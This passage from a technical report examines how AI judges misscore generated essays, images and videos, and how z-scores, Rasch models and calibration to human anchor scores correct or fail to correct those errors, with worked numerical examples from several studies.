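The audit then tested several remedies that were not in the original plan. The first was calibration with an anchor set, which is a fixed group of essays with trusted human scores. Without calibration, the judges' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 191 points. Subtracting a judge's average error on ten anchor essays reduced this to 167, and using 100 anchors reduced it to 160. A straight-line correction, which also adjusts for compression, reached 154 with 100 anchors, but the improvement over 160 was too small to be sure of. A more flexible correction did worse, at 178, because it fitted chance patterns in the anchor set.

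Most of the error therefore remained. Shifting or stretching the scores cannot remove interactions and noise, and the human scores also contain errors. Calibration had a much larger effect on pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed under Nova Lite. Calibration with 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised the share of wrongly passed essays from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

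The audit tested a monitor that detects version changes by scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the judge and comparing the results. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, but the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays. The monitor requires no human scores because it compares two versions of the judge. The same procedure should work with a fixed set of images, although the number of images needed would depend on how consistently the change affects them.

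The third remedy, a separate call for each axis, concerns halo and is discussed below.

### Scores that are too high, too low or too close together

Visual judges show the same kinds of error. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with human ratings of generated videos on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 240 videos covering 16 axes, with and without a rubric. The researchers used either the number it wrote or the expected score from its token probabilities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a different set of about 1,000 videos, and only its written numbers were available.

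| Judge and method | Mean | Standard deviation | Judge minus people | Pairs ordered correctly, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rubric, written | 4.75 | 0.20 | +1.10 | 54 |
| Qwen, no rubric, expected | 4.19 | 0.26 | +0.55 | 190 |
| Qwen, rubric, written | 4.65 | 0.28 | +1.00 | 56 |
| Qwen, rubric, expected | 4.42 | 0.47 | +0.77 | 181 |
| Gemini, no rubric, written | 3.56 | 1.50 | −0.40 | |
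| Gemini, rubric, written | 3.37 | 1.16 | −0.58 | |

Qwen rated videos higher than humans rated the same videos, and Gemini rated them lower. A written 4 from Qwen without a rubric is well below its average, whereas a 4 from Gemini is above its average. The two judges' test sets differ, so the gap between their means doesn't reflect only a difference in severity.

Without a rubric, Qwen's written scores were so close together that 182 of the 240 pairs tied. The expected score broke almost all of these ties, mostly in the right direction. Adding a rubric nearly doubled the standard deviation of the expected scores, from 0.26 to 0.47, which Tang and colleagues count as an improvement. But Qwen ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly with the rubric, and its scores varied about twice as much when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. If a change stretches the real differences and the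 noise by the same factor, it spreads the scores out without making it easier to tell videos apart.

With Gemini, the rubric raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59 but made the underestimation worse. Gemini's large standard deviation without a rubric could come from a stretched scale or from noise, and the standard deviation alone doesn't show which.

Qwen's bias also varied by axis. With a rubric and expected scores, its ratings were 1.68 points too high for pacing and 1.64 too high for consistency, but 0.23 too low for rhythm. These figures are rough because there were only 15 videos per axis, but they fit the results of Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, whose image judge was too generous only about artifacts. The model needs a separate severity for each combination of judge and axis.

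Tang and colleagues reduced several of these errors at once by training Qwen on 480 pairs of videos, using the difference between the human scores in each pair. Qwen's bias fell from +0.61 to +0.16. Its standard deviation rose from 0.46 to 1.33, and this time agreement improved too, with the Pearson correlation rising from 0.24 to 0.51.

A judge's severity with text may not carry over to visual material. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24 text outputs an average score of 0.50, close to the human average of 0.48. It gave 24 visual outputs an average of 0.49, while the human average was 0.67. The rank correlation between its scores and human scores was 0.79 for text and −0.26 for visual outputs. With only 24 visual cases, the negative correlation is compatible with no relationship, but the difference from the text result is large.

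Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, compared 16 vision-language models that scored physical errors in videos, such as objects passing through each other. The models that reported more error overall also left a wider gap between the worst and best videos. This is plausible because zero means no error on this scale, so a judge that reports little error has little room to separate good videos from bad. (The paper calls the judges that report more error lenient, but this report calls them severe.) The more and less severe halves of the group had almost the same average correlation with human ratings. The comparison is loose because each model used its own set of axes, but the result matches the essay audit's finding that severity is a poor indicator of how well a judge ranks.

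### Rating the raters of audio descriptions

A Rasch analysis can also measure a judge's accuracy, which is easy to mistake for severity. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. The study used ten videos with three descriptions each, one by a volunteer and two by models. A panel of three experts set a reference score from 1 to 5 on each of six axes. Then 25 other people and 19 vision-language models rated the same descriptions.

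The researchers gave each rating 2 points if it matched the experts' rating, 1 if it was one point off and 0 if it was further away. They analysed these scores with a partial credit model, which extends the Rasch model to answers that can be partly right. It estimates how difficult each description is to rate and how able each rater is. People did slightly better than the vision-language models on most axes, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The vision-language models were weakest at judging whether the narration should have paused the video or fitted into gaps in the dialogue.

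Ability here means closeness to the experts' ratings, whatever the direction of the error. A rater who is always one point too high and one who is always one point too low both get partial credit (1 point) every time, so the analysis can't show which is severe. The scoring can also reward raters who use a compressed range. A judge that gives everything a 3 gets full credit when the experts gave a 3, partial credit when they gave a 2 or a 4, and no credit when they gave a 1 or a 5. Do and colleagues warn that hedging towards the middle of the scale can look like skill. Many of the models' written reasons were vague or misapplied the criteria, which adds to that concern.

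The analysis also produces fit statistics, which measure how predictably each rater behaves given their estimated ability. The expected value is 1, and the researchers accepted 0.75 to 1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well above this range on several axes, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL mostly stayed within it. One of the 25 people also rated erratically, reaching 2.56 on one axis.

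### When correlated axes are halo

Judges' scores on different axes usually rise and fall together. This could be **halo**, where a single overall impression affects every score. It could also reflect real differences in quality, because generators that follow the prompt well also tend to draw clean hands.

Adding axes to the model shows why the correlation alone can't settle the matter. Leaving out stretch, the score on axis $a$ is

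$$x_{ija} = q_{ia} + s_{ja} + h_{ij} + e_{ija}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the judge's overall impression of the output beyond its real quality. It has no $a$ because it is the same on every axis. In these two invented cases, real quality has a variance of 1 on each axis:

| | Real correlation between axes | Variance of $h$ | Variance of noise | Correlation between axis scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
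| No halo | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The scores correlate equally in both cases, but only the first judge has halo.

To separate halo from real quality, the essay audit used the Rasch model to predict each axis score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the axis's difficulty, then correlated the residuals across axes. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the 12 judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained human raters on English ones. This result narrowly met the planned criterion for concluding that the judges show more halo than people.

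Those figures came from different essays and rubrics, however. When the judges scored two of the English sets on the same axes as the trained raters, the result reversed:

| | Judges, median | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The human raters' figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to their scores alone. This statistic changes too much with the other raters in the analysis to be a good basis for comparing studies, and the audit does not settle whether judges have more halo than people.

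Its remedy, scoring each axis in a separate call, has better support. On the same 125 essays, it cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges tested. *H-Adapter* (2026), a paper on transferring hairstyles between photographs, also gives its image judges separate prompts for the hair, the rest of the picture and artifacts.

As a different check, Cao and colleagues predict human ratings of a video from all the axis scores, then from their average alone. If the separate scores predict no better than the average, they add nothing to the overall impression. This helps find redundant axes, but it can't prove halo, because the average would also be enough if people weighted every axis equally.

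Outputs that are good on one criterion and bad on another provide a more direct test of halo. In *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), judges compare pairs of answers to questions about images. For 315 of the 425 prompts, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. A judge that relied only on its overall impression would choose the same answer on every criterion, so it would be wrong on at least one criterion for each of these prompts. The best models were right on every criterion for only 33% of the open-ended prompts and 53% of the reasoning prompts, even though they judged one criterion at a time. Halo is only one possible reason for the errors, since a judge can also misread a single criterion. The pairs were also hard by design, because Xiong and colleagues dropped those on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

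To isolate the cause further, an evaluator could distort the bicycle's front wheel a little more, change nothing else and see whether the score for prompt alignment falls. Huang and colleagues came close to this test with the sticker that lowered scores for instruction adherence. Halo would explain that drop, but so would a sticker that distracted the judges. Evaluators could help separate the two explanations by degrading the image on one axis at a time and checking with people that only the intended axis has changed.

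## What z-scores change and what they leave alone

Severity and range compression both come from the way a judge uses its scale. An evaluator can correct for them without human scores by converting each score $x$ to a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a reference set, usually all the outputs that the same judge scored on the same axis.

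In the five-image example, Judge P's scores of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 become −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The human scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 become the same numbers, so P's two-point leniency disappears. Judge Q's scores become −1.9, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They have the same mean and standard deviation as the others, but their spacing is as uneven as before.

In the additive model, subtracting the mean removes the severity $s_j$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch $b_j$. The division removes the stretch accurately only for a judge with little noise, because noise and interactions also add to $\sigma$. Suppose real quality contributes a standard deviation of 1 point to a judge's scores, and noise and interactions together contribute the same amount. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1} \approx 1.41$. An image whose real quality is one standard deviation above average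 gets a z-score of 0.71 on average, whereas an error-free judge would give it 1. The 0.71 is also the judge's correlation with real quality. So z-scores give two judges the same overall spread, but the less accurate judge's scores still respond less to quality.

### Earlier use with human raters

Some people score everything higher than others, so researchers were standardising human ratings long before model judges existed. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) had online workers rate the fluency of translated sentences on a sliding scale. They converted each worker's ratings to z-scores using that worker's mean and standard deviation.

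They measured agreement after reducing the ratings to two categories, roughly good and bad. Among workers who passed a quality check, kappa was 0.34 with raw ratings and 0.48 with z-scores. They advise caution about this gain, because kappa rose even more, from 0.33 to 0.51, when they included the workers who had failed the check. For z-scores, the boundary between the two categories also moved to the median of all ratings, which could have changed kappa by itself. Among workers who passed the check, the system that ranked second of 11 on raw ratings ranked sixth on z-scores, though each system had few ratings and most gaps between systems were small.

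The annual machine translation competition WMT made standardised ratings its main method in 2017, according to *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021). Studies of picture quality use them too. *Satellite Streaming Video QoE Prediction* (2024) standardised each participant's moment-by-moment ratings of streamed video within each viewing session, because people interpret and use rating scales differently.

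For its overall ratings, the same study used a statistical model instead. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) explains a model of this kind, in which rater $i$ gives video $j$ the rating

$$u_{ij} = \psi_j + \Delta_i + v_i X$$

where $\psi_j$ is the video's quality, $\Delta_i$ the rater's bias, $v_i$ the rater's inconsistency and $X$ random noise with a standard deviation of 1. As in a Rasch analysis, a program estimates all the quantities together. A fuller version in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) also estimates how ambiguous each video is, and needs no separate z-score step.

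The two approaches differ most in how they treat a careless rater. After standardising, someone who clicks at random has the same standard deviation as someone who watches carefully, so both count equally in an average. The model weights each rater in proportion to $1/v_i^2$, so a rater with twice the inconsistency counts a quarter as much. But it has no term for stretch, so it doesn't correct a rater who uses only part of the scale.

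### Equal weights, unequal influence

Z-scores also change how much each axis contributes to a combined score. Suppose a judge's scores for prompt alignment and absence of artifacts are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5. The variances are then 4 and 0.25, so if an evaluator adds the raw scores with equal weights, alignment accounts for 4 / 4.25 = 94% of the variance of the total. The resulting ranking is close to a ranking by alignment alone.

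With correlated axes, the share of axis $a$ in the total $T$ is

$$\frac{w_a \, \text{Cov}(x_a, T)}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

where $w_a$ is the weight the evaluator chose. If the two axes above correlate at 0.5, alignment's share is 86%. This share is sometimes called the effective weight, as opposed to the nominal weight $w_a$.

Unequal influence can decide which image wins. Let the mean be 6 for alignment and 8 for artifacts, with the same standard deviations as before:

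| | Alignment | Artifacts | Raw average | Alignment z | Artifacts z | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 8 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Image B | 7 | 8.25 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A has the higher raw average, but B scores higher once the ratings are converted to z-scores. A's one-point lead in alignment is 0.5 standard deviations, while B's 0.75-point lead in artifacts is 1.5.

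Averaging z-scores is the same as taking a weighted average of the raw scores, apart from a constant and a change of units. Each axis gets a weight proportional to $1/\sigma$, which here is 20% for alignment and 80% for artifacts. With those weights, A's raw scores average 7.6 and B's average 8.0.

Neither ranking is inherently correct. An evaluator who uses z-scores assumes that a difference of one standard deviation matters equally on every axis. That is reasonable if the artifact scores are close together because the judge uses only a narrow part of the scale. But if they are close together because all the generators draw clean images, z-scores exaggerate trivial differences. The evaluator can't tell which is the case from the standard deviation alone, but can from a small set of human scores, because people's artifact scores would be widely spread if the judge were compressing real differences.

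### Magnified noise

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise along with everything else. If re-query noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points on both axes, it amounts to 0.2 standard deviations for alignment and 0.8 for artifacts. The table shows what this does to the combined score, counting re-query noise as part of the standard deviations above:

| | Alignment | Artifacts | Raw average | Average z |
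|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Noise variance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Almost two thirds of the variance in the artifact scores is noise. This hardly affects the raw average, because the artifact axis has little influence on it. Standardising gives that axis the same influence as alignment, which lowers the reliability of the combined score from 0.92 to 0.66.

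One solution is to average several calls per axis before standardising. With four calls, the reliability of the artifact scores rises to 0.69 and that of the average z-score to 0.84. The evaluator could also give the noisy axis a lower weight or report it separately. The repeat calls used to measure the noise floor provide the data for choosing between these options.

### The choice of reference set

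A z-score depends on the other outputs in the reference set, so adding a new generator can change the order of the old ones. Here are three generators, with average scores on two axes, and then the same three with a fourth:

| | First axis | Second axis | Raw average | Summed z, three generators | Summed z, four generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 8 | 7.00 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Y | 8 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
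| Z | 7 | 5 | 6.00 | −1.22 | −0.86 |
| W | 1 | 6.5 | 3.75 | | −1.67 |

Adding generator W moves X ahead of Y in the z-score ranking, although the raw scores and averages of X and Y stay the same. W does so poorly on the first axis that the standard deviation rises from 0.82 to 2.69, which shrinks Y's two-point lead over X from 2.4 standard deviations to 0.7. On the second axis, W's score is exactly average, which slightly lowers the standard deviation and so increases X's lead when measured in standard deviations.

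An evaluator can avoid such reversals by calculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once, on a fixed set of outputs, and reusing them for every later generator. Adding a generator then doesn't change how the others rank, though the choice of the fixed set still does. Fixed values also make results from different months comparable, as long as the judge hasn't changed. If an evaluator recalculates them each time, a generator's z-score can fall from 0.5 to 0.2 just because its competitors improved.

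Another method uses no reference set at all. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), which compares scoring scales for text judges, converts every score to a range from 0 to 100 using the ends of the scale:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S_{\text{raw}} - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 100$$

Linear rescaling to a range of 0 to 100 turns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 75, and a 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 into 67. This makes scales of different lengths compatible. It doesn't correct severity or compression, or change the relative influence of two axes that already have the same scale.

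### Standardising by axis, by judge or by prompt

The evaluator also has to decide which scores to standardise together. Standardising all of one judge's scores on each axis together gives the axes equal influence. When several judges score the same outputs, standardising each judge separately also removes differences in severity and gives the judges equal influence on the average. In the video study by Tang and colleagues, Gemini's scores with a rubric were about four times as widely spread as Qwen's written scores, so a raw average of the two would mostly follow Gemini's. Using z-scores would weight them equally, which is an improvement only if Qwen's scores deserve that weight.

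Standardising within each prompt, as reinforcement learning methods often do with rewards, removes differences in difficulty between prompts. If every generator answers every prompt, subtracting each prompt's mean doesn't change the ranking of the generators' averages, because it shifts every average by the same amount. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can change the ranking, because prompts on which the generators hardly differ then count as much as prompts that separate them clearly.

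Small groups are a particular problem when standardising within prompts. With two outputs per prompt, the better one always gets a z-score of 1 and the worse one −1, so scores of 5.0 and 5.1 give the same result as scores of 1 and 10. If all the scores are equal, the standard deviation is 0 and the z-score is undefined. WMT removed workers who gave every translation the same rating. Standardising within prompts also hides whether any of the outputs are good, since the best of four bad images still gets a positive z-score.

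#### When judges score different outputs

Standardising by judge can erase real differences in quality if the judges have scored different outputs. Suppose two judges have identical standards. One gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 to three images from a weak generator, and the other gives 7, 8 and 9 to three from a strong generator. Both sets of z-scores are −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the real four-point gap between the generators disappears. As Knowles explains, z-scores don't distinguish a lenient rater from one who got a batch of good outputs.

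WMT's human ratings show that this happens in practice. In one format, almost every rater's batch contained sentences from all the competing systems. In the other, raters scored whole documents, so there was often no room for every system in a batch of about 100 sentences. Knowles removed some entries from the data, recalculated the z-scores and counted the language pairs in which the order of the remaining systems changed:

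| Removed from the data | Batches of sentences | Batches of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were swaps between close competitors, but some altered the statistical conclusions. In the English-German results for 2020, Knowles kept all the data and lowered the scores of the human translations, without changing the ratings of the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 made AFRL significantly better than PROMT_NMT, but dividing them by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better.

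Knowles suggests having every rater score the same calibration set and calculating each rater's mean and standard deviation from that set alone. WMT collected ratings of this kind in 2022, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses them to examine how individual raters use the scale. Raters may behave differently on the calibration set than on the rest of their work. This risk is easier to avoid with model judges, because an evaluator can usually have every judge score every output.

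### What stays the same

Within one reference set, z-scores never change the order of outputs on an axis. For any two scores,

$$z_1 - z_2 = \frac{x_1 - \mu}{\sigma} - \frac{x_2 - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma}$$

and since $\sigma$ is positive, the difference keeps its sign. Equal scores stay equal. The Spearman correlation with human scores, which depends only on order, therefore stays the same. So does the Pearson correlation, because converting $x$ to $z$ divides both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for $r$ by $\sigma$.

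Converting scores to z-scores can't make a judge more valid on an axis. If the scores had a correlation of 0.46 with human scores, the z-scores do too. The conversion also doesn't make the distribution bell-shaped. If most images got the top score, those images all get the same z-score.

Z-scores don't remove halo either, because they don't change the correlation between two axes. An evaluator could remove halo by subtracting each image's average across all axes, because the overall impression $h_{ij}$ is the same on every axis. But this would also remove real differences in overall quality. An image with scores of 9, 8 and 9 would get the same results as one with 2, 1 and 2.

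Z-scoring also doesn't remove interactions between judges and outputs. If a judge adds one point to every image with warm light and the standard deviation is 2, those images keep an unearned advantage of half a standard deviation. Combining several judges doesn't help if they share the preference, as in the sticker experiment by Huang and colleagues.

These limits apply to one axis and one reference set. Z-scores change the order of outputs when an evaluator combines axes or combines scores from separate reference sets. The new order may be better or worse, depending on whether the new weights suit the purpose.

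### Z-scores in a published benchmark

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) uses z-scores to combine the three axes of its benchmark, Ekphrasis. The benchmark covers text, not pictures, but its published figures show clearly what standardising does. Fourteen language models each wrote plans for 400 images. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the plans in pairs on usefulness, novelty and expressiveness, meaning how precisely the description fixes an image in the reader's mind. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength that predicts its chance of winning, turned these choices into an expected win rate for each model on each axis.

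The standard deviation of win rates across the 14 models was about 0.18 for usefulness, 0.25 for expressiveness and 0.15 for novelty. Because these spreads differed, Luo and colleagues standardised each axis before averaging. This amounts to weighting the raw win rates 34% for usefulness, 25% for expressiveness and 41% for novelty.

Using z-scores barely changed the ranking. A plain average of the published win rates gives the same order except for Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek R1, which are nearly tied either way. Some of the gaps between models changed more. Kimi K2.6, the most novel of the models, leads Grok 4.3 by 0.61 to 0.60 in average win rate, but by 0.68 to 0.49 in average z-score.

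The choice of reference set matters more. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an average z-score of 0.96, and GPT-5.4 came second with 0.92. Standardising the published scores again over only the top ten models puts GPT-5.4 ahead, 0.89 to 0.82. The four weakest models had very low win rates for usefulness, so removing them shrinks the spread in usefulness more than the spread in novelty, and GPT-5.4's large lead in usefulness counts for more. Rerunning the benchmark with ten models would also change the win rates, so this calculation shows only the effect of the z-scores. It suggests that the order of the top two depends on which weak models the benchmark included.

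The greater weight on novelty doesn't seem to have added much noise. When the judge saw the same pair twice, it repeated its choice 77% of the time for novelty, the axis with the narrowest spread, and 68% of the time for expressiveness. The judge may also be biased towards long answers, since the longer description won 67% of the comparisons for expressiveness. Length may partly reflect useful detail, but converting the expressiveness scores to z-scores doesn't remove whatever bias there is.

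Luo and colleagues also turned plans from six of the models into pictures and had people compare them. People had a clear preference in 147 pairs, and their choice matched the benchmark's order in 142 of them. But two of the six models came from the top of the ranking, two from the middle and two from the bottom, so the check supports the ranking in broad terms but can't show whether z-scores or raw averages order close competitors better.

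### Calibration to human scores

A z-score of 1 means that the judge rated an image higher than most of the reference set, but not that the image is good enough to use. Determining whether it is good enough requires calibration, which maps the judge's scores onto an outside standard. The evaluator collects human scores for an anchor set, fits a rule that predicts them from the judge's scores, and applies the rule to new outputs.

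The simplest such rule is a straight line. If $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and $r$ is the judge's correlation with them, the line with the smallest squared error is

$$\hat{y} = \mu_h + r \, \sigma_h \, z$$

This is the judge's z-score converted back to the human scale, except that the factor $r$ pulls a poor judge's predictions towards the human mean. If people's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation is 0.5, an image with a z-score of 2 gets a calibrated score of 7 instead of 9. That is the best guess on average, but it means few images will pass a high threshold, even if people would have passed many of them.

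A monotone map is more flexible. It can bend anywhere, as long as a higher judge score never leads to a lower calibrated score. Isotonic regression, the standard method, sorts the anchor outputs by judge score and averages neighbouring groups wherever the human scores go down. If outputs that the judge scored 6, 7 and 8 have average human scores of 4, 6 and 5, the method merges the last two groups, and with equally large groups both get 5.5. Applied to Judge Q, the two kinds of map give:

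| | A | B | C | D | E | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | |
| Judge Q, raw | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Judge Q, straight line | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Judge Q, monotone map | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The perfect result in the last row is misleading because the map has a separate level for each of the five images it was fitted to. New images would not match as well. A flexible map needs more anchors than a simple one. In the essay audit, a flexible correction did worse than a straight line even with 100 anchors.

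An increasing linear map keeps outputs in the same order. A monotone map can create ties but never reverses the order of two outputs. Neither kind of map, applied to a single axis, can repair halo or an interaction. A curved map can, however, change the order of generators' averages. Under Judge Q's monotone map, the average of a generator with scores of 1 and 10 falls from 5.5 to 5, while the average of one with scores of 7 and 7 falls from 7 to 4, so the first generator moves ahead.

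Fitting a curve to human scores was also common for older metrics. HDR-VDP's *Comparison of quality metrics for the LIVE database* relates each metric to human ratings with an S-shaped logistic curve that flattens at both ends.

#### A test on photographs and paintings

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, tested calibration on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They gave it short profiles of real raters, with details such as age and experience of art, and had it rate pictures as each of them. The pictures came from two sets of photographs, PARA and EVA, and a set of paintings, LAPIS. The model gave its most common answer between 34% and 56% of the time, compared with 5% to 30% for people, and most of its scores were above the human average.

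A separate isotonic map for each dataset was fitted on half of the pictures and applied to the other half. In the main results, this cut the error in a picture's average rating by 42% to 66%. The profiles don't explain the improvement. On both sets of photographs, a plain prompt without profiles was slightly more accurate after the same calibration.

They also tested maps from one dataset on another. The table gives average errors on a scale from 0 to 1. These come from an earlier run of the model, so the raw errors differ slightly from those in the main results. The last column gives the error from assigning every picture its dataset's mean human rating.

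| Pictures | Raw scores | Map from the same dataset | Maps from the other two | Always the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA photographs | 0.184 | 0.062 | 0.070 and 0.083 | 0.103 |
| EVA photographs | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.085 and 0.094 | 0.081 |
| LAPIS paintings | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.086 and 0.100 | 0.105 |

A map borrowed from another dataset always gave more accurate scores than the raw ones, but never matched a map from the same dataset. Before calibration, the model was less accurate than a program that ignored the pictures and always gave the mean (last column), although that program needs some human ratings to calculate the mean. More than half of the improvement from calibration in each row could come from just giving the mean. On EVA, both borrowed maps were still less accurate than always giving the mean.

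PARA and EVA both contain photographs, yet the map from the LAPIS paintings worked better on each of them than the map from the other photograph set. Similar content therefore does not guarantee that a map will transfer. The datasets also had different raters and original rating scales, and either difference could affect the fit. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad did not test their maps on generated images. An evaluator of image generators should collect anchors from those generators and recheck the map for each new generator.

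### Calibrated confidence

Calibration can also refer to a judge's confidence in a choice. A judge is calibrated in this sense if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. Such probabilities can help decide which cases to pass to people.

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, improve this kind of calibration by having GPT-4o compare two images under several versions of the instructions, for example as a landscape artist or as a graphic designer. Each version yields a probability that the first image is better, and the method takes a weighted average of these probabilities. If two versions give 0.9 and 0.6, equal weights produce 0.75, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 produce about 0.68.

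The weights come from a small number of pairs with known human preferences. A version of the prompt gets more weight if it gave high probabilities to the images that people preferred, and an extra term in the calculation keeps the weights from collapsing onto a single version. Slyman and colleagues also sort images into groups by appearance and learn separate weights for each group $g$. For a pair of images $x$ and a prompt version $a$, the final probability is

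$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_g p(g \mid x) \sum_a w_{ga} \, p(y \mid x, a)$$

where $p(g \mid x)$ measures how well the images fit the group and $w_{ga}$ is the weight of version $a$ in that group.

They tested the method on 14,400 pairs of generated images, with ten prompt versions and 20 labelled pairs for learning the weights. The calibration error below is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its actual accuracy:

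| | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen at random | 0.260 | 66.7% |
| Best prompt on the labelled pairs | 0.127 | 81.2% |
| Plain average of ten prompts | 0.142 | 80.4% |
| Learned weights, no image groups | 0.114 | 81.0% |
| Learned weights with image groups | 0.091 | 82.0% |

Compared with the plain average, the full method lowered the calibration error of the confidence scores by about a third but raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. It was less successful in a second test, which used images that differed in features such as the age or gender of the person shown but matched their prompts equally well, so the ideal confidence was 50%. The full method's confidence averaged about 70%, compared with about 66% for the plain average.

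None of this changes a score. A judge can be well calibrated about which of two images people would prefer and still score both two points too high. Slyman and colleagues suggest that their method could produce error intervals for ratings, but they tested it only on choices between images.

### Choosing a correction

An evaluator who ranks outputs on one axis with one judge can use the raw scores, since z-scores would give the same order. An evaluator who combines several axes should first try to decide how much a one-point difference on each is worth. If they can, raw scores with explicit weights are easier to understand than z-scores. If they can't, standardising is a sensible default, provided that re-query noise is small compared with the spread of scores on each axis. Noise with a standard deviation 0.7 times the total standard deviation makes up about half of the variance.

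Z-scores computed separately for each judge are appropriate when several judges have scored the same outputs and the evaluator wants each judge to count equally. If the judges scored different sets of outputs, their means and standard deviations should be computed from the outputs they all scored. In either case, fixing the outputs used for these statistics before a leaderboard opens prevents later entrants from changing the order of earlier ones.

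Using a judge's scores for a filter or a minimum standard requires calibrating them to human scores on outputs of the same kind (anchors). With few anchors, subtracting the judge's average error is the safest correction. The evaluator can fit a straight line or a monotone map instead if it does better on held-out anchors. If the judge's scores on an axis correlate too weakly with people's, no rescaling of that axis will help, and the evaluator needs a different judge, a better rubric or human raters.

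## Using the scores as training labels and rewards

Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025), in *Pico-Banana-400K*, describe how Apple built a dataset for training image editors. Google's image model Nano-Banana edited real photographs according to written instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same company, scored each edit on four axes. The overall score is a weighted mean, shown here for an invented edit:

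| Axis | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction compliance | 40% | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Seamlessness | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Preservation of the rest of the picture | 20% | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| Technical quality | 15% | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Total | | | 0.76 |

An edit counts as a success if it scores above about 0.7, so this edit passes even though it only half follows its instruction. It would pass with any compliance score above 0.25 if its scores on the other three axes were perfect. An untouched photograph would fail, because those three axes contribute at most 0.6 to the total.

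*WeLM-Image*, the Tencent report mentioned earlier, gives the instruction more influence by multiplying. Its reward for edits is

$$r = r_P \, (0.4 + 0.4 \, r_C + 0.2 \, r_Q)$$

where $r_P$ is the score for following the instruction, $r_C$ for leaving the rest of the picture alone and $r_Q$ for visual quality, all from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.54. An edit with 0.25 for following the instruction can't get more than 0.25, however good it looks.

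Apple's pipeline made up to three attempts at each instruction and stopped at the first success. Qian and colleagues kept about 258,000 successful edits. They also paired about 56,000 failed attempts with successful edits so that a model can learn from the contrast. They discarded instructions on which all three attempts failed.

Retrying gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the generator can't carry out an instruction, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of failed edits. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$. When one passes, a failed edit enters the dataset as a success. If the judge had correctly rejected an earlier attempt, the dataset also gains a pair of bad edits, with one labelled good.

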